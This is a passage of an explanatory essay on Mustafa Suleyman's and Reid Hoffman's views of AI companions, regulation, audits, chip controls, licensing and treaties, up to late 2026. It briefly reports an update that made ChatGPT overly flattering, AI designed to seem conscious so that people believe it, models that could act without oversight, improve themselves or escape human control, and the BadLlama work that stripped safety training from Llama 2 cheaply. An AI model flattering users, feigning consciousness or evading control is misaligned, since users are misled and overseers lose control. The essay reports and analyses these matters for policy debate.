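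It shows even less about Pi. The participants used a general assistant, most of them briefly, for a little over five minutes a day on average. Pi's average conversation was about six times as long, and its users had chosen a product that Inflection built for emotional support. They may have been lonelier to begin with, and Pi's questions about their friends may have helped or made no difference. To find out, someone would have had to offer Pi to a randomly chosen half of a group of lonely people, withhold it from the rest, and follow both halves for months.

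Still, the results are a reason to doubt the simplest version of the founders' case, that more kind conversation is always better. They fit Hoffman's five minutes of conversation much better than Inflection's 33.

### What the founders said later

Hoffman remained hopeful. In January 2025, *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (Liedtke, 2025) reported his view that AI could ease social isolation because it is "infinitely patient". That May he responded to Zuckerberg on his own podcast, and the episode notes summarise his view that AIs can be great companions but not great friends. Business Today (2025) quotes him as saying that no AI tool today is capable of friendship, and that a tool that pretends otherwise is "actually harming the person".

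This mostly extends what he said in 2023, when he had already described Pi as a companion and insisted that it was "not a replacement" for other people. But his treatment of the pretence of friendship changed. In 2023 he stressed the good that Pi could do, and his idea of safety included amplifying the positive. By 2025 he was describing a specific way a companion could hurt its user, and the same episode discussed age limits.

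Suleyman's position had moved further by August 2025, when he published the essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. It was about what he called seemingly conscious AI, which shows all the outward signs of consciousness and so persuades people that it is conscious, whether or not it experiences anything. He thought developers could build it within two or three years, largely from existing techniques. He feared that many people would believe AI was conscious strongly enough to demand rights or even citizenship for it, and he urged companies to leave out the features that make it seem conscious.

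Parts of this were already in his account of Pi. He told Greymatter in 2023 that an AI is an "it", a piece of software his company had designed. The ban on romance carried over to Microsoft, where in October 2025 he ruled out building chatbots for erotica. But his list of what makes an AI seem conscious included fluent language, an empathetic personality and a long memory, which were Pi's main selling points. He had also spoken of Pi as having its own values and boundaries, and that kind of language encourages people to see it as a person.

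In 2023 Suleyman treated warmth and memory as benefits, and romance and hostility as the things to guard against. He now regards warmth and memory as part of the danger when developers combine them with an AI's claims to have feelings or a self. It isn't obvious how much warmth and memory a company can add before users believe the AI has feelings or a self even without such claims. Two months after the essay, Microsoft gave Copilot's voice mode an animated face called Mico, which changes colour and expression in response to what the user says.

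## Regulation, and whether those who build AI can also restrain it

The chapter list for Suleyman's episode of *Possible* has no chapter on regulation. The hosts had covered the subject seven weeks earlier with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, in a chapter called "Regulating AI". It may have come up with Suleyman during the nuclear comparison or the discussion of AI's downsides. Suleyman's proposals are in *The Coming Wave* and his other interviews, and Hoffman's are in other podcasts and *Superagency*, his January 2025 book on AI.

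### The ten steps

Suleyman thinks regulation is necessary but not enough. Many people expect laws to manage AI as they manage cars, planes and medicines. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes his response, that this is "the classic pessimism-averse answer". Governments already have to cope with declining trust, inequality and polarised politics, and he doubts they can handle AI by legislation alone. His last chapter therefore sets out ten steps, which he pictures as circles that start with the engineers and widen to take in the whole of society:

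1. Technical safety: fund an "Apollo program" of research on keeping AI and biotechnology under control.
2. Audits: let outsiders check what developers have built and whether the safeguards work.
3. Choke points: use the few suppliers that everyone depends on to slow development and buy time.
4. Makers: get the people who worry about the technology to help build it.
5. Businesses: change the legal structure of companies so that directors weigh more than profit.
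6. Governments: hire people who understand the technology, and license those who develop its most advanced forms.
7. Alliances: agree limits between countries by treaty.
8. Culture: encourage developers to report their failures so that others can learn from them.
9. Movements: build public pressure for all of the above.
10. Coherence: make the other nine work together, since none is enough alone.

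*Keeping AIs in Their Box*, a review in Diplomatic Courier, found the steps generally sensible, while the Air University reviewer thought most of them were out of reach. Both could be right. Few people would object to more safety research or more honest reporting of failures, but the tenth step requires rival companies and rival states to do nearly everything on the list at about the same time.

### Audits, chips, licences and treaties

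Suleyman told Herrick that developers currently rely on red teaming, in which testers attack a new model to find how it fails. The companies mostly organise this themselves. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him in September 2023 what the law should require, his first answer was "scale audits", which would make companies disclose the size of their latest model. The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude guide to what it can do, but it is easy to measure.

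He also wanted rules to stop models from coaching people to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and a ban on using models for electioneering. Under that ban, Pi wouldn't explain the difference between two candidates. He accepted that voters would lose some useful information and that people would use open models for campaigning anyway, but he wanted at least the big providers to forbid it.

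It is less clear who should do the auditing. Suleyman liked the idea of giving academics access, but pointed out that a young researcher might soon join a competitor and bring along what they had learned. He preferred professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, because the testers' own business depends on keeping clients' secrets. But a firm that depends on a client's fees has a reason not to upset that client, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

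The choke points are mostly in the chip supply. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over any of these companies can slow AI developers anywhere. In October 2022 the United States began restricting chip sales to China, which Suleyman called "a declaration of economic war". He guessed that having to use the weaker chips still on sale there slowed Chinese developers by only 30% to 50%, because they could buy more of them. He expected losing access to the next generation to hurt them much more.

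In the Financial Times that September, he proposed that the United States allow Nvidia to sell its best chips only to buyers who accepted safety standards, at a minimum the voluntary commitments that Inflection and six other companies had made at the White House in July. Unlike a chip embargo, which slows one country, this condition would have applied to American companies too.

Licensing would go further. *The Coming Wave* proposes allowing only certified developers to build the most advanced systems, and requiring them to meet binding safety standards to keep their licence. A regulator could then stop a company before it released something dangerous. But a large company can afford a licence much more easily than a small one, so the policy would tend to protect firms like Suleyman's own.

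Suleyman looked to arms control as a model for AI treaties. One precedent in The Coming Wave is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to before any army had used them widely. In an October 2023 radio interview carried by KALW (2023), Suleyman compared the controls he wanted to nuclear non-proliferation. The interviewer, Steve Inskeep, pointed out that this system is imperfect but does limit access, then raised the book's point about the plummeting cost of computing. This falling cost is the main difficulty, because it means an AI treaty would have to cover companies and, before long, individuals, as well as a few dozen governments.

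### What Suleyman expected in 2023

Wiblin noticed an apparent contradiction in Suleyman's forecasts. Suleyman thought it plausible that within two years an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business, yet he saw no need to slow down for about ten years. Suleyman replied that the business would still need some human help, such as registering the company and managing the bank account. More importantly, he separated misuse from autonomy. He thought people might soon use AI to do serious harm, but that an AI slipping out of human control was a medium-term problem.

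Suleyman's ten-year figure was approximate. He said he could only forecast in rough blocks of time, and that he gave a "nontrivial percentage" to some existential threat within the decade. He also named two capabilities that would bring the danger closer: models that set their own goals and act without oversight, and models that improve themselves by rewriting their code or retraining. He said Inflection was working on neither.

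Developers have moved quickly towards both. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. By Suleyman's own criteria, his ten-year estimate should now be shorter, although this doesn't show that the original estimate was wrong, and the self-improvement he described was unsupervised.

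He thought Meta's release that summer of Llama 2, a leading open-weight model, had been good for the world and had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe. But he worried that open-sourcing future models, a hundred to ten thousand times larger, could give small groups the powers of a state. He admitted that this position was awkward for someone who had raised so much money to build closed models, and called it "a bit of a total conflict of interest".

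Two of Suleyman's more specific judgements about open models were wrong. He thought it would be "pretty hard" to strip the safety training out of one. Within two months, Pranav Gade and colleagues had done it to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200, as they reported in the paper *BadLlama*. He was also confident that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years, but by December 2026 the best was about three months behind on Raschka's index. These errors make his worry about future releases more urgent, because people have less time to prepare and the safeguards are easier to remove than he thought.

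### Hoffman's position

Hoffman favours iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing AI systems in stages and correcting them based on how people use them. The argument is that nobody can foresee in a laboratory how millions of people will use a product, so developers learn more about its faults by releasing it while it is still fairly weak, and that delay also harms people who go without the benefits. On Masters of Scale he said that a medical assistant and a tutor on every phone were already in sight, and that governments should ask how to get those benefits to most people quickly while reducing the risks. In a January 2025 interview (Fortune, 2025), he said that he wrote *Superagency* partly because humans are generally bad at transitions.

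Hoffman's method works well for faults that a company can notice and repair. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its overly flattering ChatGPT update within days. The method works badly if the first serious fault is a catastrophe, or if the developer has published the model's parameters and can't take them back. It therefore depends on someone ruling out the worst outcomes before release.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hoffman refused to sign. On Masters of Scale he called the letter "relatively laughable and silly" and said it was wrong about both human nature and how technology develops. The notes to his June 2023 conversation with Clearer Thinking contain a more careful objection, that only ethically minded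 people are likely to show restraint. If so, a voluntary pause would give the lead to whoever cared least about safety. This is a strong argument against a pause that developers can ignore, but a weaker one against a pause that governments enforce, which the letter also called for if the companies wouldn't act.

Hoffman returned to the question in his debate with Aza Raskin. According to the Center for Humane Technology's introduction, we need "aligned collective intelligence", but everyone worries about aligned artificial intelligence (systems that do what people intend). Even if every company built an aligned model, the outcome could still be bad if competition rewards whoever releases first. Iterative deployment doesn't really solve this problem, because each company corrects only its own product.

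In 2025 he also discussed an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. The full version would be hard to reconcile with iterative deployment, because a drug company runs years of trials before its product goes on sale, whereas Hoffman wants much of the learning to happen after release. A lighter version, in which a regulator quickly tested each new model for a few extreme dangers, would fit his approach and give Suleyman much of what he wants.

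Hoffman and Suleyman agree on more than their tone suggests. Neither supported the pause, both wanted governments involved, and both thought criminals and hostile states were a more pressing danger than machines taking over. They differ over what should happen when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Hoffman would usually release it and watch closely. Suleyman wants someone to have the power to stop it and would accept losing some benefits, as he did with elections.

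Suleyman's emphasis also shifts with his audience. He described talk of AI taking over as "fear-mongering" to Hoffman, but told Wiblin that misalignment, where a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend, was "a super critical issue" that needed ten times as many people working on it. He explained that he had only been criticising public discussion of it as a tactic, because in his experience officials stopped listening when someone brought up superintelligence. That is a reasonable view about persuasion, but it makes his public statements a less reliable guide to how worried he is.

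### Warning of a race while running in it

Wiblin asked Suleyman whether he was speeding up the race he warned about. The book calls for buying time and slowing down, yet Inflection was building one of the largest supercomputers in the world. Suleyman said the company was already training models larger than GPT-4 and would have 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by December.

Suleyman denied it. He said a larger chatbot was not dangerous in itself, because it lacked autonomy, and that the real threat was the spread of power to too many people. He added that larger models had proved easier to steer. He also argued that the incentives were so strong that others would build these systems whether or not he took part, and that by taking part he could influence the outcome, as he had when Inflection signed the commitments at the White House. He said he would step back from autonomy and self-improvement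 when the time came.

The argument from incentives is the weakest part of Suleyman's case, because every other company can use it too. Everyone in a race can believe, correctly, that dropping out alone would change nothing. The argument also conflicts somewhat with his claim to influence. If Inflection was too small to speed up the race, it probably couldn't make it much safer either. Taking part in the White House meeting may be an exception, since a small company can argue for a rule that binds everybody, but the rules that came out of that meeting were voluntary.

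He also claimed that people have to build advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. Inflection's record gives this little support. By September 2023 the company had published its models' scores on standard tests but nothing about its alignment methods, so other developers could learn little from those methods. It also never released a model on the scale that Wiblin was worried about. Inflection-2.5, its last model before Suleyman left, was trained with about 40% of the computing used for GPT-4, according to the company.

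Suleyman is candid about his earlier attempts to restrain AI from inside the companies building it. When Google bought DeepMind, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale, and Hoffman sat on it. Suleyman later helped set up a nine-member external council that could only advise Google. It took two years to arrange and collapsed within about a week of its announcement in 2019, after protests over the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He and his colleagues had also tried to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected, but Google's parent company lost interest after the council failed. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he told Wiblin. These episodes are good evidence for his view that regulation has to come from outside, and a reason not to rely on any company's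 promise to restrain itself, including his own company's.

### Superintelligence at Microsoft

In 2023 Suleyman said of Inflection, "We're not trying to build a superintelligence." In November 2025 he announced a team at Microsoft to build one. Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own, so its earlier restraint was at least partly contractual.

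He calls the goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay under human control and mostly work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. He ruled out an unbounded, highly autonomous system, and told Mishal Husain that December that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its control. This fits what he had said since moving to Microsoft. In AI Hack Code's *Mustafa Suleyman Interview Defining AI Intelligence*, he called full autonomy dangerous and said he wanted only "narrow veins of autonomy", where an agent has a specific goal and limited freedom to act.

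So Suleyman has kept the limit on autonomy in principle but changed his mind about the goal. A narrow medical system is probably safer than a general agent, and it may still do a lot of good. But Microsoft decides how narrow the system must be, and it competes with companies that are building general agents. According to the profile published with the AI Hack Code interview, he announced seven new models at Microsoft's Build conference in 2026 and expected the computing used for training to grow another thousandfold in the coming years.

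He has also become less willing to call AI development a race. In Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep216 mustafa suleyman agi race transcript* (2025), he said he wasn't sure there was one, because a race implies a finish line and a single winner. In the same answer he said, "We're all going as fast as we possibly can." Hoffman made a similar argument the following year, in Pioneers of AI's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*. Several companies may well be able to prosper, but competition is still dangerous if it makes each of them move faster than it would alone, which is how the book describes the problem.

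### What governments have done since 2023

The White House commitments of July 2023 covered internal and external security testing, protection against theft, and help for outsiders who report flaws. Suleyman wanted some of them made law. That October, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, which was close to a scale audit, Suleyman's simplest proposal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months later.

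Trump then partly reversed course. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

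This is the nearest any American government has come to containment in Suleyman's sense, since officials took two leading models out of use for 19 days. It worked because Anthropic held the only authorised copies, and the government could not have done the same to an open-weight model. The framework is also not quite the licensing system he proposed, in which developers would know the standards in advance. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot judge whether the government applies it fairly or whether the tests are any good.

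Congress has not passed a law that would replace it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to Suleyman's licences, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, resembles his audits and choke points. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

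Governments have used the chip supply much more readily. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to get around the earlier controls. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. If that is right, choke points do slow development, as Suleyman said they would. But the United States is using them to stay ahead of China, and it hasn't made American developers accept safety standards in return for chips.

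That use of the third step makes the seventh harder, because China has less reason to sign a treaty with a country that is trying to hold it back. Still, Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Arms-control treaties have worked best when states wrote down precise limits and let each other check them, and the United States and China have not yet done either for AI.
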